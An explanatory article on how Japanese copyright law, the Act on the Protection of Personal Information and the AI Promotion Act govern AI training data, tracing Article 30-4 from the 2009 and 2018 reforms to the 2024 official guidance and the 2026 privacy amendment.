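# Japan's laws on data for AI, from the 2018 copyright reform to the 2026 privacy amendment

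## The three areas of law that govern AI training data in Japan

Japan governs the data used for artificial intelligence mainly through two general statutes: the Copyright Act of 1970, which protects authors, and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) of 2003, which protects the people whom data describe. The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the first in 2018 and the second in 2026. Both amendments widened what a developer may do without asking permission. In May 2025, the Diet also passed the AI Promotion Act, which concerns the government's own plans for AI more than data. The three laws serve different purposes, different officials oversee them, and a developer can comply with one while breaking another, although observers often treat them as one consistent pro-AI policy.

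### What a developer does with data

A generative AI model, which writes text or draws pictures on request, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer trains it by running huge quantities of examples through it and adjusting the numbers to improve the output. The legal scholar Kurita, in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* ("AI, Machine Learning and the Rights of Individuals"), divides the work into collecting data, processing them into a dataset, and building the trained model. Passing data to another organisation and generating output once the model is in service also matter in law.

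A company that wants to build a Japanese chatbot might use a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. Suppose the saved pages include a short story, a table of temperatures, a woman's public diary of her cancer treatment, and a forum post naming a neighbour as an ex-convict. The two older laws apply to almost everything the company does next with these pages, while the AI Promotion Act sets no penalty for any of it.

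| What the developer does | Copyright Act | APPI |
|---|---|---|
| Collects pages | Saving a page copies the works on it (Article 21) | The company needs a stated purpose; sensitive information in principle needs consent (Articles 17, 20, 21) |
| Copies and cleans the data | Each new copy is a reproduction; translating or reworking a text is adaptation (Articles 21, 27) | Use must stay within the stated purpose (Article 18) |
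| Shares the dataset | Authors hold separate rights over transfer and online transmission (Articles 23, 26-2) | Giving personal data to a third party, or sending them abroad, in principle needs consent (Articles 27, 28) |
| Trains the model | Copies made during training are reproductions (Article 21) | Use must stay within the stated purpose (Article 18) |
| Generates output | Output that repeats an author's expression can infringe | Uses that could encourage unlawful acts remain forbidden (Article 19) |

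Without exceptions, these rules would be nearly unworkable on the open web. Kurita points out that a crawler's operator would have to decide whether each item is a copyright work or sensitive information, find the owner or the person concerned, and get an answer. This burden could amount to a ban. Kurita adds that constant, detailed consent requests may turn consent into an empty formality, and that letting people withdraw particular information from training could make models less accurate, though this last point is a prediction and would depend heavily on who withdrew what. Kurita also acknowledges that the law secures creators' economic independence by letting them refuse use of their work and so bargain over a price.

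### Copyright: expression, copies and permission

Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, defines a work as "a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments" in the literary, academic, artistic or musical domain. Authors do not need to register their works, so the short story and most of the diary are protected from the moment they are written. The temperature table is not protected because it does not express anyone's thoughts. News items that convey only facts are also unprotected.

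Under the Copyright Act, only the author has the right to reproduce a work, and reproduction includes physical replication by any means. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the government subcommittee that studied AI and copyright, explains in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) that feeding a work into a computer is reproduction to the extent that it makes a physical copy. A company can therefore infringe even if it never publishes or shares the copy.

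A developer thus needs permission unless an exception applies. Japanese law lists specific exceptions, such as those for private copying and quotation, and has no equivalent of American fair use, under which courts weigh each unlicensed use on its merits. The most important exception for AI is Article 30-4, which permits uses of a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the work expresses.

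Copyright protects expression, but not ideas, facts, methods, algorithms, genres or artistic styles. When ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of the animation house Studio Ghibli, Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT 'Ghibli Craze' Sparks Japan's Response* summarised the Japanese authorities' position that imitating the style alone raises little copyright difficulty, but that showing someone beside the character Totoro or recreating a scene from *Spirited Away* could infringe copyright. An illustrator whose style a model has learned may therefore lose commissions to it and still have no ordinary infringement claim over the pictures.

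Courts judge AI output by the same test they use for human copying, which requires similarity and dependence. Similarity means that a person can perceive the essential expressive features of the earlier work directly in the new one, a standard that Ueno traces to a 2001 Supreme Court judgment. Dependence means that the new work drew on the earlier one, so two people who independently write the same verse do not infringe each other's rights. A winning claimant can have the use stopped even if the user acted innocently, but damages require intent or negligence, according to the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*.

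Chambers reports that lawyers do not usually regard a trained model's weights as a copy of anything, because they are statistical results and contain no expression that a person could perceive. If a model has memorised a text and can reproduce it almost word for word, the question of copying arises again when it generates output. Lawful training is not a defence if the output infringes copyright.

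### Personal information: when consent is necessary

Under the APPI, a business may generally collect and use personal information without consent if it specifies its purpose and tells people what that purpose is, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). A public notice usually suffices, although a business that collects details directly from someone in writing must normally tell that person the purpose beforehand. Businesses must keep to the specified purpose and may not obtain information by deception.

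Personal information here means information about a living individual whom it identifies, either by itself or when easily combined with other information. The APPI, in the version published as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), requires consent in four main situations:

- Acquiring sensitive personal information. This category covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime, plus further items that the Cabinet can add. No consent is necessary if the person concerned, a public body, a news organisation or certain others have already made the information public. The imaginary crawler may therefore take the cancer diary, which its author published herself. The forum post about the neighbour is a different case, and the company would need the neighbour's consent.
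- Giving personal data to a third party. "Personal data" is personal information organised into a searchable database, so this rule bites once a company has built something it can share. A contractor working on the company's behalf does not count as a third party. For data that are not sensitive, a company can also use an opt-out procedure, notifying the regulator and stopping when a person objects.
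- Giving personal data to a third party abroad. The company must first tell people about the destination country's privacy system. It can skip consent if the regulator has recognised that country's protection as equivalent to Japan's, or if the recipient maintains equivalent safeguards of its own.
- Using information beyond the stated purpose. A business may revise the purpose on its own authority only if the new one has an appreciable link to the old.

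All four have exceptions, including for legal obligations, emergencies in which consent is hard to get, and academic research. The research exception leaves universities less restricted than companies.

The law therefore places fairly light limits on what a business does with ordinary data in-house and much stricter limits on sharing it. A&O Shearman notes that it has no counterpart to the "legitimate interests" ground in European law, under which a company can sometimes share data because its own reasons outweigh the effect on the individual. For AI, the law is most restrictive when companies pool data. Under the existing rule, as Chambers describes it, a developer that receives customer records from several companies and matches them person by person to train a model needs every individual's consent. The 2026 amendment's statistics exception, which waives consent for producing statistics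 and similar general results, is meant to address this problem.

The APPI also gives companies two ways to alter data so that lighter rules apply. One is pseudonymisation. If a chain of clinics replaces its patients' names with random codes and locks away the key, its records are pseudonymised, which means a patient can be identified only by combining them with other information. The chain may then use the records for a purpose unrelated to the original one, provided it publishes the new purpose, and it is exempt from some duties, such as reporting leaks. It may not try to re-identify or contact the patients. It also may not give the records to outsiders, apart from contractors, successors to the business and partners in a disclosed joint use, unless another law allows it.

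Anonymised data are processed more heavily than pseudonymised data. The business must follow the regulator's standards to ensure that nobody can identify the individual or restore the original information. It may then give the data to anyone without consent, but it must first publish the categories of information they contain and how it will supply them, and it must tell the recipient that they are anonymised. Pseudonymisation therefore suits a company training a model on its own records, while anonymisation suits one that wants to share data. However, anonymisation removes detail that models often learn from.

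### AI policy: what a promotional statute does

The AI Promotion Act is a type of law that is very common in Japan and easy for outsiders to misread. It most closely resembles a "basic law" (*kihonhō*), a statute that sets the direction of national policy in an important field. The land ministry's note *「基本法」とは* ("What a Basic Law Is") counted 38 in force, most of which set out a purpose, principles, who is responsible for what, and a government plan. They often create a special body to advance the policy. A basic law has the same formal rank as any other statute, but it seldom affects citizens' rights and duties directly, and most of its provisions urge action or outline programmes.

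Individual laws, unlike basic laws, create concrete rights and duties and provide the means of enforcing them. A government council on disability policy drew this distinction in *基本法と個別法の性格について* ("On the Character of Basic Laws and Individual Laws", 2010). Statutes with "promotion" in the title tend to resemble basic laws, and Miyazaki's *「基本法類」の構造分析* (2017) analyses "basic" and "promotion" acts as a single family. This family has grown so fast that some scholars speak of legislative inflation.

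Chambers calls the AI Promotion Act a framework statute and notes that it prescribes no penalties. A novelist whose books a developer had copied would have no remedy under it and would have to sue under the Copyright Act. The APPI combines a framework with enforceable rules. The regulator's slides, *個人情報保護法の基本* (2022), describe its opening chapters as a basic law for the whole country. Its later chapters impose duties on businesses and public bodies, with criminal penalties at the end.

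### How a Japanese law comes about, and who is in charge

The Cabinet drafts most of the laws that the Diet passes. Work usually begins years earlier in an advisory council, where scholars and interested parties debate what to change. Copyright reform goes through the Cultural Council, part of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy. Privacy reform is handled by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), an independent commission that enforces the APPI and writes its detailed rules. Kuroda, Uehara and Sasaki (2025) explain that privacy reform keeps returning to the agenda because the 2020 amendment of the APPI requires the government to review the law every three years.

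Next the Cabinet approves a bill and submits it to the Diet. Cabinet approval does not make the bill law, though foreign reports sometimes treat it as if it did. In one house, a committee examines the bill and votes on it, then the full house votes, and the other house repeats these steps, as the bar association journal NIBEN Frontier (2025) explains. A committee may attach a supplementary resolution, a non-binding list of requests that guides the later rules. After the bill passes, it is promulgated, which means it is formally published as an act and given a number.

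Even after an act passes, it may not take effect for some time. The Cabinet approved the 2026 privacy amendment on 7 April, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and it was promulgated as Act No. 56 on 17 July, but the Cabinet has until 17 July 2028 to bring its main provisions into force. The Cabinet and the PPC also settle much of the substance in this interval. *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), by the PPC's secretariat, sets out the layers of privacy law: the act, Cabinet Orders, the PPC's rules, then guidelines and published questions and answers. Each layer fills gaps left by the one above. In copyright, official guidance such as the General Understanding of 2024 interprets the statute but isn't binding, and the courts make the final decision on what the statute means.

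The Cabinet Office, a government department separate from the Cabinet of ministers, works on national AI policy with the communications and economy ministries and runs the government's intellectual property strategy. The Digital Agency is responsible for the My Number Act, the law on Japan's national identification numbers, which the 2026 amendment also changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Copyright Act amendment (Act No. 53 of 2009) |
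| 2018 | Copyright Act amendment (Act No. 30 of 2018) |
| 1 January 2019 | Entry into force of Article 30-4 |
| November 2023 | Start of the PPC's review of the APPI |
| 15 March 2024 | General Understanding on AI and Copyright |
| June 2024 | PPC interim summary of its review |
| 2025 | Newspaper lawsuits against Perplexity |
| May 2025 | Passage of the AI Promotion Act |
| September 2025 | Full entry into force of the AI Promotion Act |
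| 9 January 2026 | PPC policy for reform of the APPI |
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet approval of the APPI amendment bill |
| 10 July 2026 | Passage of the APPI amendment |
| 17 July 2026 | Promulgation of the APPI amendment (Act No. 56 of 2026) |
| August 2026 | Principles-Code on generative AI and intellectual property |
| December 2026 | Consent exceptions of Act No. 56 not yet in force |

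## The copyright exceptions of 2009 and 2018

Japan first let developers copy works for computer analysis in 2009, when the Diet added Article 47-7 to the Copyright Act through Act No. 53. Ueno calls this the world's first exception for text and data mining, which means having a computer search a large body of material for patterns. In 2018 the Diet replaced it with the broader Article 30-4, which AI developers in Japan now rely on.

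### What Article 47-7 allowed

The 2009 amendment, which was aimed at routine computer processing, also created exceptions for search engines, server operators' backup copies, and the temporary copies that any computer makes as it runs. The Agency for Cultural Affairs (2019) explains in its guidance on the 2018 reform, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* ("Basic Approach to the Flexible Exceptions"), that these exceptions were created because the copies technically infringed copyright but did not unfairly harm copyright owners.

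Article 47-7 let anyone record a work on a storage medium, or adapt it, as far as necessary for data analysis by computer. Data analysis meant extracting elements such as words, sounds or images from many works, or from a large volume of other information, and comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing them. The article excluded only databases compiled for use in data analysis.

Companies could use the 2009 exception for profit. The lawyer Taichi Kakinuma stressed this point in STORIA's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, an article written shortly before the new law took effect, and recalled that it always greatly surprised seminar audiences. Ueno had already called Japan a "machine learning paradise" in a September 2017 column, so the nickname is older than Article 30-4, and Japan first got it because of the 2009 exception.

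That exception had a serious gap, because it covered recording and adapting a work but not handing the copies to anyone else. Another article of the Act listed the exceptions under which people could pass on the copies they had made, and Article 47-7 was not on the list. Kakinuma concluded that it protected only a business that did everything itself, from collecting raw data to training the model. Three common practices fell outside it:

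- making a dataset for other people to train on, and selling it to the public or posting it online
- training a model on a dataset and then selling or giving away the dataset
- sharing a dataset within a consortium, for example among companies that pool translated sentences to build a translation engine

A company could perhaps give a dataset to one specific recipient, since an author's right over transfers applies to transfers to the public. But who counted as a specific recipient was unsettled, and Kakinuma says the courts had interpreted the idea extremely narrowly.

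Some people also doubted whether the word "statistical" covered deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, in which a network with many layers of calculation adjusts itself to its training examples. Akiyama (2019), a former official in the agency's copyright division who worked on both amendments, describes this doubt in *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* ("Outline and Legislative Process of the 2018 Amendment"). Kakinuma thought that most lawyers believed the article did apply. The doubt was probably more of a nuisance than a barrier, whereas the ban on sharing datasets stopped businesses from doing something useful.

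### From "Japanese fair use" to three layers of harm

The 2018 reform grew out of a debate about whether Japan should adopt something like American fair use. Ueno (2021), in *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, dates the debate from 2007. Supporters of fair use complained that Japan wrote each exception for one situation, so a harmless new technology could be illegal because nobody had foreseen it. The exceptions already filled 34 articles, according to Okumura's (2017) lecture slides, *著作権法制の明日* ("The Future of Copyright Law"). In its annual intellectual property plan for 2009, the government promised to reach a conclusion on a "Japanese fair use" clause within the fiscal year.

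In January 2011, a subdivision of the Cultural Council proposed exempting three kinds of use, including uses in which nobody enjoys the work's expression, but the Diet's 2012 amendment reduced the proposal to a few narrow provisions. One of them, on testing recording technology and similar uses, was numbered Article 30-4 until the present article replaced it. Critics later mocked the 2012 result as fair use with its bones removed. In a panel discussion published as Akiyama, Ikemura and colleagues (2019), *平成30年著作権法改正の評価と課題* ("The 2018 Copyright Amendment: Evaluation and Issues"), the lawyer Satoshi Ikemura, who worked on the 2012 amendment at the agency, said he had drafted a clause much like today's Article 30-4, but the government's legal reviewers immediately rejected it.

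Industry asked again in May 2015, when Miki Sakakibara of JEITA, the electronics industry association, proposed a flexible clause and presented twelve business examples, including services that gather and use "big data" from the internet (Sakakibara (2015), *著作権分科会に提出した活用ビジネス12の具体例と柔軟性のある規定の提案*). Two months later the agency asked the public which uses needed an exception, and received 112 requests. A working team graded each request on its clarity, justification and priority. Slides for the same symposium by the legal scholar Takeshi Maeda, Maeda (2019), *柔軟な権利制限規定について* ("On the Flexible Exceptions"), list the uses that were selected. They include search services, data analysis services, copying in parts of computer systems that users don't see, and reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to see how it works. Translation services were also selected, but the reform left them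 out.

In March 2017, a review board at the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters pointed out the dataset-sharing gap in Article 47-7 in a report on new kinds of information. The Cultural Council's copyright subdivision raised the same gap in its April 2017 report and decided against adopting the American model of fair use.

The Council had asked specialists in constitutional law, criminal law, economics and other fields to estimate what an open-ended clause would do. In a survey of listed companies, about 80% of respondents said they would start a new business only if they were certain, or nearly certain, that it was legal. Only about 20% thought they could use a clause like fair use. The Council inferred that such a clause would encourage few legitimate projects. But listed companies are probably more cautious than start-ups, so the survey may understate the benefit.

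The Council also expected a vague rule to increase infringement, because many people in Japan knew little about copyright and such a rule could encourage careless copying. Owners would then struggle to recover their losses. Sawada (2018), a lawyer on secondment to the agency, notes in *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* ("Outline of the 2018 Act") that Japan has no fixed statutory damages and does not make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. The Recording Industry Association of Japan was spending about ¥100 million a year on fighting infringement and recovering about ¥3 million in damages. There were also two constitutional objections to a vague rule: that an elected legislature should settle political conflicts over rights, and that a law with criminal penalties should be clear about what it forbids.

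Akiyama reports that the Council examined the history and was not convinced by a popular argument from some supporters of fair use, that Japan had lost its search market to Google because its copyright law was strict.

The Council proposed separate exceptions whose flexibility would depend on how much each kind of use could hurt copyright owners. It sorted uses into three layers.

| Layer | Kind of use | Proposed rule | Example |
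|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not normally harm owners, because it is not the use for which works exist | Highly flexible | Data analysis, now in Article 30-4; computer caches, in Article 47-4 |
| 2 | Also not a normal use, but may cause slight harm | Fairly flexible, within stated purposes | Short extracts in search results, now in Article 47-5 |
| 3 | May cause real harm, but serves an important public interest | Specific limits that the legislature chooses | Turning a whole book into an audiobook for disabled people |

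The scheme placed AI training in the first layer, for uses that supposedly did not harm copyright owners. This classification did more to broaden the new exception than any detail of its wording.

### Article 30-4, clause by clause

Article 30-4 consists of a general permission, three examples and a closing limit. The general permission, in the English version from Japanese Law Translation, lets people exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if they do not aim to enjoy, or let someone else enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it.

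The words "in any way" close the old gap by covering everything copyright controls, including transferring copies and sending them online. The agency confirms in its guidance that a company may give training data to a third party, as long as the data is used only for AI development.

The enjoyment condition rests on the theory that copyright exists so that authors can be paid by people who read, watch or listen to their works. The law gives authors control over copying and distribution because these steps come before enjoyment and are convenient points at which to collect payment. If nobody will enjoy a copy, the author loses no such payment. Ueno (2021) therefore describes uses without enjoyment as outside copyright's inherent scope. STORIA acknowledges that a work can also be valuable to an engineer who wants to analyse it, but on this theory copyright does not protect that value.

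The theory is coherent, but anyone who believes that authors deserve a share of any income their works help to produce has no reason to accept it. It also does not follow from the right of reproduction, which covers physical copies whatever their purpose. The theory was easier to accept in 2018, when few people expected the results of data analysis to compete with the works analysed.

The agency considers a purpose to involve enjoyment if the act aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional needs through viewing the work or similar means. Only people can enjoy a work in this sense, so a program that processes a novel does not enjoy it. A company's description of its purpose is not decisive. For example, if a company invites a large audience to a film and calls the event a test of new visual technology, the circumstances show that people are there to watch the film.

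The exception does not apply if a use has any enjoyment purpose, even a secondary one. The guidance gives the example of an electronics shop that plays a commercial Blu-ray disc all day so that customers can compare televisions. The shop wants to sell televisions, but it knows that customers will also enjoy the film, so it needs permission. A drawing class that copies famous manga to teach technique also needs permission, for the same reason. In 2024 officials applied this rule to developers who train a model partly so that it will reproduce the original works.

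Akiyama said at the 2019 symposium that the phrase "thoughts or sentiments" does not bar developers from extracting ideas from a work. Such a bar would reverse the usual principle that copyright does not protect ideas. The drafters took the words from the Act's definition of a work, and enjoying the thoughts expressed means the same as enjoying the expression. A researcher may therefore copy detective novels to find out what tricks their plots use.

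The three examples are testing technology for recording and other uses of works, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. They illustrate the general permission without limiting it. At the symposium, the lawyer Kensaku Fukui gave the example of a program that uses a single photograph of flames to make any other picture, such as one of a hummingbird, look as if it were on fire. Data analysis requires a large volume of information, and the speakers disagreed about whether one photograph was enough. Koji Okumura argued that it was, because a computer processes it as a mass of pixels. Maeda thought the answer did not matter, since the general permission would apply anyway if the new picture did not resemble the flame photograph. Ueno warned that the output must not retain the original's creative expression. An app that restyled users' photographs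 in the style of the film director Makoto Shinkai had got into trouble because parts of Shinkai's skies remained in the results.

AI training falls under the second example, data analysis. The Japanese definition no longer includes the word "statistical", although Japanese Law Translation's English text still refers to "other statistical analysis" and Ueno's English article quotes the same wording. A side-by-side comparison published by SOFTIC, a software information centre, shows *tōkeiteki na kaiseki* ("statistical analysis") in the old Article 47-7 and only *kaiseki* ("analysis") in the new Article 30-4. The agency says it dropped "statistical" deliberately, so that copying works into a database for deep learning would qualify. Because the Japanese text is the law, a developer doesn't need to prove that its method is statistical.

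The new definition also leaves out the old requirement to use a computer. A researcher may photocopy newspaper articles and analyse them on paper.

The phrase "to the extent considered necessary" limits the amount of use. In the agency's example of a manufacturer that copies paintings to test a printer, a court may suspect that somebody wants to enjoy the pictures if the manufacturer copies more than the test reasonably requires. The guidance on AI training sets no numerical limit. Models usually improve with more data, so a developer can generally argue that it needs a great deal.

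The proviso at the end withdraws the permission if a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work, its purpose and the way it is used. Article 47-7 had no such general limit. The agency explains that the earlier exceptions covered narrow situations in which nobody expected unfair harm, while Article 30-4 could apply to uses that nobody had yet imagined. International treaties also oblige Japan to protect authors' legitimate interests when it creates exceptions.

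Under the agency's test, a use falls within the proviso if it conflicts with the work's existing market or obstructs a potential future one. The agency gives the example of a database sold for data analysis, where copying it for the same purpose takes away a sale. Nagaoka, a deputy commissioner of the agency, had given the Diet the same answer on 6 April 2018, according to STORIA, so the new proviso kept the old exclusion for such databases.

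This example is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the article. Nobody enjoys a database of this kind as literature or art, yet the law protects its owner's interest. Kakinuma argued that the proviso should generally apply only where people could enjoy the works themselves. One example was a seller who scans every comic by one artist and markets the files as training data, although buyers could simply read them. This narrow interpretation cannot explain the database example, which Kakinuma also accepted. If the market for data sold for analysis is worth protecting, it is difficult to determine how far that market extends, and the 2018 Act leaves that to the courts.

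### Article 47-5 and short extracts

Article 30-4 covers copying works for use in a computer system. It does not let the operator show people parts of the works, because people may enjoy what they see. Article 47-5 lets the operator show small parts when this accompanies a useful computer service.

The older rule applied only to internet search engines. The new article covers services that find where information is and services that analyse data and provide the results. A book search service may show a few lines around the keyword, and a plagiarism checker may show the passage that a student seems to have copied. A medical service that recommends a treatment may quote part of the research behind its recommendation. The Cabinet can add other services by order. The agency invited suggestions after the Act passed, but by October 2019 it had found no service that needed adding. Ueno saw this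 power as new because it would give the executive a share in a task usually assigned to the legislature or the courts.

The extract must come from a work that is already public, and the use must be minor, judged by the proportion of the work shown, the amount and the image quality. A service's social value does not justify a longer extract. The extract must also be incidental to the result, so a service whose answer consists of the work itself does not qualify. A search engine meets this condition because it mainly supplies an address and adds a few lines so that users can check it.

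The agency says that Article 47-5's proviso may exclude even a short extract from the exception if it harms the copyright owner too much. For example, a dictionary entry may give readers all they needed from the dictionary, and a clip of a film's climax may satisfy their wish to see the film. The proviso also excludes a service that knowingly shows material from an infringing source.

The article's second paragraph lets operators copy whole works to prepare these services and lets one company build a search database for another. Operators must protect the database from leaks, consult published guidance or a knowledgeable person about the law, and give the public a way to contact them. Internet search services must also get approval before using material behind a password, and must leave out pages whose owners have refused through a customary signal, such as a robots.txt file, which tells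 automated programs which parts of a site to avoid.

Article 47-5 matters most for AI when a system looks up documents and quotes from them in its answers. The exception is not needed for a model that has only been trained on works and repeats none of their expression.

### What the law does not require

Article 30-4 is unusual for the conditions it leaves out. Ueno considers Japan's exception more robust than those of other countries for several such reasons:

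- Any person or organisation may use it, including a company working for profit. Many foreign exceptions favour research.
- Owners cannot opt out. The duty to respect robots.txt concerns search results under Article 47-5 and has no counterpart in Article 30-4.
- The developer does not need lawful access to the work or a lawful copy of it. A picture that somebody uploaded illegally is not excluded for that reason alone.
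- The article does not limit the types of act it permits, so it covers sharing as well as copying.

The article also does not require the developer to pay. The legislators knew how to write such a rule, because the same Act lets schools send works to students online without permission but gives copyright owners a right to compensation.

A copyright owner who objects to AI training may still be able to rely on a contract. The agency says that reverse engineering software does not infringe copyright under Article 30-4, even if the software's terms forbid it, but that users should pay attention to those terms. A developer who has agreed to a website's terms could face a similar question. Ueno also insists that the "paradise" covers only training, not a model's output.

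### A million images under the old law and the new

Suppose a company in Japan downloads a million images from the web, labels them, trains an image generator on them and passes the labelled collection to a partner that wants to train its own model. The table shows the legal position before and after 1 January 2019, assuming nobody plans to view the images for their own sake or reproduce them in the output.

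| Step | Under Article 47-7 | Under Articles 30-4 and 47-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Download and label the images | Allowed, even for profit | Allowed |
| Train the generator | Probably allowed, with some doubt about "statistical" | Allowed |
| Pass the dataset to one partner | Outside the exception; perhaps lawful if the partner counts as a specific recipient | Allowed if the partner uses it only for AI development |
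| Share it with a consortium or sell it to the public | Infringes without permission | Allowed on the same condition |
| Show a few sample images on the sales page | Outside the exception | Allowed if the samples are minor and incidental, in Kakinuma's view |

The reform therefore changed little for companies that did not share their data, but it mattered much more to businesses that specialise in one stage of the work, such as preparing data for others.

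Several facts could change the result. If 50,000 of the images came from a database that its owner sells for machine learning, copying them would probably fall under the proviso. If the partner let its staff browse the collection for pleasure, Article 30-4 would not cover the transfer. Images belonging to Disney would receive no special treatment because, as Kakinuma explains, the applicable law depends on where the use takes place, not on the owner's nationality. Downloading and labelling in Japan on a Japanese server would almost certainly fall under Japanese law. If the company rented a server in another country, the applicable law would be less clear.

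### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The Cabinet approved the bill on 23 February 2018 and submitted it the same day. The House of Representatives passed it on 17 April and the House of Councillors on 18 May. It was promulgated on 25 May as Act No. 30 of 2018, and the provisions on data analysis came into force on 1 January 2019.

Akiyama says that copyright owners' organisations disliked fair use but did not reject the government's alternative. This distinction between fair use and Article 30-4 mostly reconciles accounts that copyright owners resisted the reform with accounts that Article 30-4 attracted little attention until generative AI arrived. On the Council's analysis, it would have been reasonable for owners to fear that a vague clause could encourage infringement that was too expensive to challenge in court. The three-layer scheme addressed this concern by reserving the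 widest exceptions for uses that seemed harmless.

According to Akiyama, the business organisations that actively supported the bill included Keidanren, the main federation of large companies, and the Japan Intellectual Property Association. In May 2018, a Keidanren director, Yoshimura, told a House of Councillors committee that the plan was the best available and would strongly support innovation.

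Akiyama had helped to prepare the bill and so had reason to remember broad agreement, but other participants described a similar mood. Ikemura, whose 2012 reform had been unpopular, told the symposium that comments on the new one were mostly favourable and admitted to being jealous. Fukui, whose law firm represents writers, publishers and theatres, praised the flexible exceptions and complained instead about the longer copyright term that Japan had introduced in the same year. In the sharpest dispute with copyright owners that Akiyama mentions, the owners wanted payment for all classroom copying but got it only for the online uses that the Act newly permitted.

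Some critics thought the reform did not go far enough. Members of the Diet asked whether industry could manage without fair use. A book published in March 2019, *これでいいのか!2018年著作権法改正* ("Is This Good Enough? The 2018 Copyright Amendment"), said in its subtitle that Japan was still far from establishing its own version of fair use.

Both houses passed the bill by a majority, according to the agency, which does not say who voted against it. Votes against it are weak evidence of opposition to Article 30-4, because the bill also dealt with education, access for disabled people and digital archives.

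Commentators on the 2018 reform were aware of AI. At a seminar for electronic publishers in July 2018, the lawyer Masayuki Matsuda listed deep learning among the uses that Article 30-4 would permit (Matsuda 2018, *平成30年著作権法改正・柔軟な権利制限規定概要と電子出版業務*). Akiyama's talk at the 2019 symposium began with a new "Rembrandt" that an AI had painted after studying the artist's work, and mentioned the app that imitated Shinkai. The possibility of imitating an artist's style was therefore familiar. But when the speakers discussed the limits of Article 30-4, they argued at greater length about music schools and parody than about AI. Fukui suggested that students who practise a song in order to perform it might not be enjoying it in the legal sense, and Ikemura and Akiyama disagreed.

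During that exchange, Akiyama described Article 30-4 as little more than a confirmation of uses for which most people would see no need to enforce copyright. This was a fair description of machine learning in 2018, when most people associated it with search, translation and pattern recognition. It was no longer fair by around 2023, when, according to Ueno, the debate intensified with the rapid development of generative AI. The article's wording had not changed, but people no longer widely believed that training was harmless to copyright owners.

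The Diet recognised that the new language was vague. Committees of the House of Representatives and the House of Councillors attached supplementary resolutions to the bill, on 13 April and 17 May respectively. Matsuda reports that the Diet, the government and the Cultural Council all thought guidelines or something similar were necessary, although the courts would decide the exceptions' outer limits. Kakinuma understood the Diet's resolution to mean that uses lawful under Article 47-7 would remain lawful.

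The agency published its guidance on 24 October 2019, nearly ten months after the exceptions took effect. It confirmed that the uses the old law had been meant to allow could continue without permission, and promised to update the guidance periodically as new services and cases appeared.

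## How officials read the copyright exception after generative AI arrived, 2023–2024

By 2023 the public could use generative AI services to make pictures and essays. Article 30-4 let developers in Japan train such services without copyright holders' permission, but many creators now objected to it, and developers were unsure what it allowed. A government subcommittee studied the problem for seven months and published its conclusions, the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, on 15 March 2024.

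### What creators and developers complained about

Some of the alarm came from 2023 news stories that falsely claimed a minister had said Japan would not enforce copyright in AI training data. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (2024) corrects the story, which had dismayed creators and pleased AI industry advocates.

Creators and performers had better-founded complaints, which the subcommittee listed in the General Understanding. They objected that developers were training on their works without permission, and even on pirated copies posted online. They feared that models would produce infringing copies in bulk, imitate their styles and voices, which copyright does not protect, and take their jobs. They wanted to know the limits of Article 30-4, what legal force a technical block against crawlers had, and whether losing work to AI-generated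 pictures counted as harm if the pictures copied nobody's expression.

Newspapers had a particular stake because some sold licences and data feeds for computer analysis of their articles, and a crawler could take much the same text from their websites for free.

Developers worried about being held liable for infringements that neither they nor their users intended, or that a malicious user had caused. Users worried about infringing by accident, and about being attacked online over pictures that did not infringe copyright.

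### Seven meetings and 24,938 comments

In its annual intellectual property plan of June 2023, the government called for clearer answers on AI and copyright. The task went to the Legal Subcommittee of the Cultural Council's copyright subdivision. The subcommittee had thirteen members: eight academics, four lawyers and a judge from the Tokyo District Court. Ueno and Fukui were members. No artist or AI company had a seat, but the subcommittee held hearings with creators, developers and users.

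It met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. On 11 December, the Agency for Cultural Affairs still listed some basic questions as open, such as whether a developer could bypass a technical block or train on pirated copies. The members had a draft by 20 December and revised it twice before the agency opened it to public comment on 23 January. By 12 February the agency had received 24,938 comments, 73 of them from organisations, according to Ueno.

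The subcommittee explained that the General Understanding is not binding because copyright law governs rights between private parties and officials do not set standards for enforcing it. The members published their views because courts had issued hardly any judgments on generative AI and they did not want the public to have to wait for court rulings. They declined to assess any particular product. Ueno recalls that at the final meeting the agency's staff even suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title.

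A comment of 12 February 2024, published on Meiji University's website, asked for the draft to state more prominently that it was not an officially approved interpretation. It objected that the draft took positions on hypothetical disputes that had not come before a court. Lawyers nonetheless rely on the final version, which Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) calls "an important practical reference".

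### Training with an enjoyment purpose

The subcommittee accepted that AI training is data analysis, which Article 30-4 lists as a use that is not for enjoying a work. It added that the exception does not apply if enjoyment is also one of the developer's purposes.

This matters most for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, often on a small set of chosen works. Suppose a company fine-tunes an image generator on 300 stills from one animated film until the generator reproduces them almost exactly. Engineers call this overfitting and usually try to avoid it, but the company does it deliberately so that people can see the film's images. It therefore needs permission to copy the stills. It would not need permission if it mixed the same stills with millions of other pictures to teach a model what forests look like.

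Enjoyment rules out the exception only when it is enjoyment of the training works, so a developer who wants to enjoy the new pictures a model will make can still use the exception.

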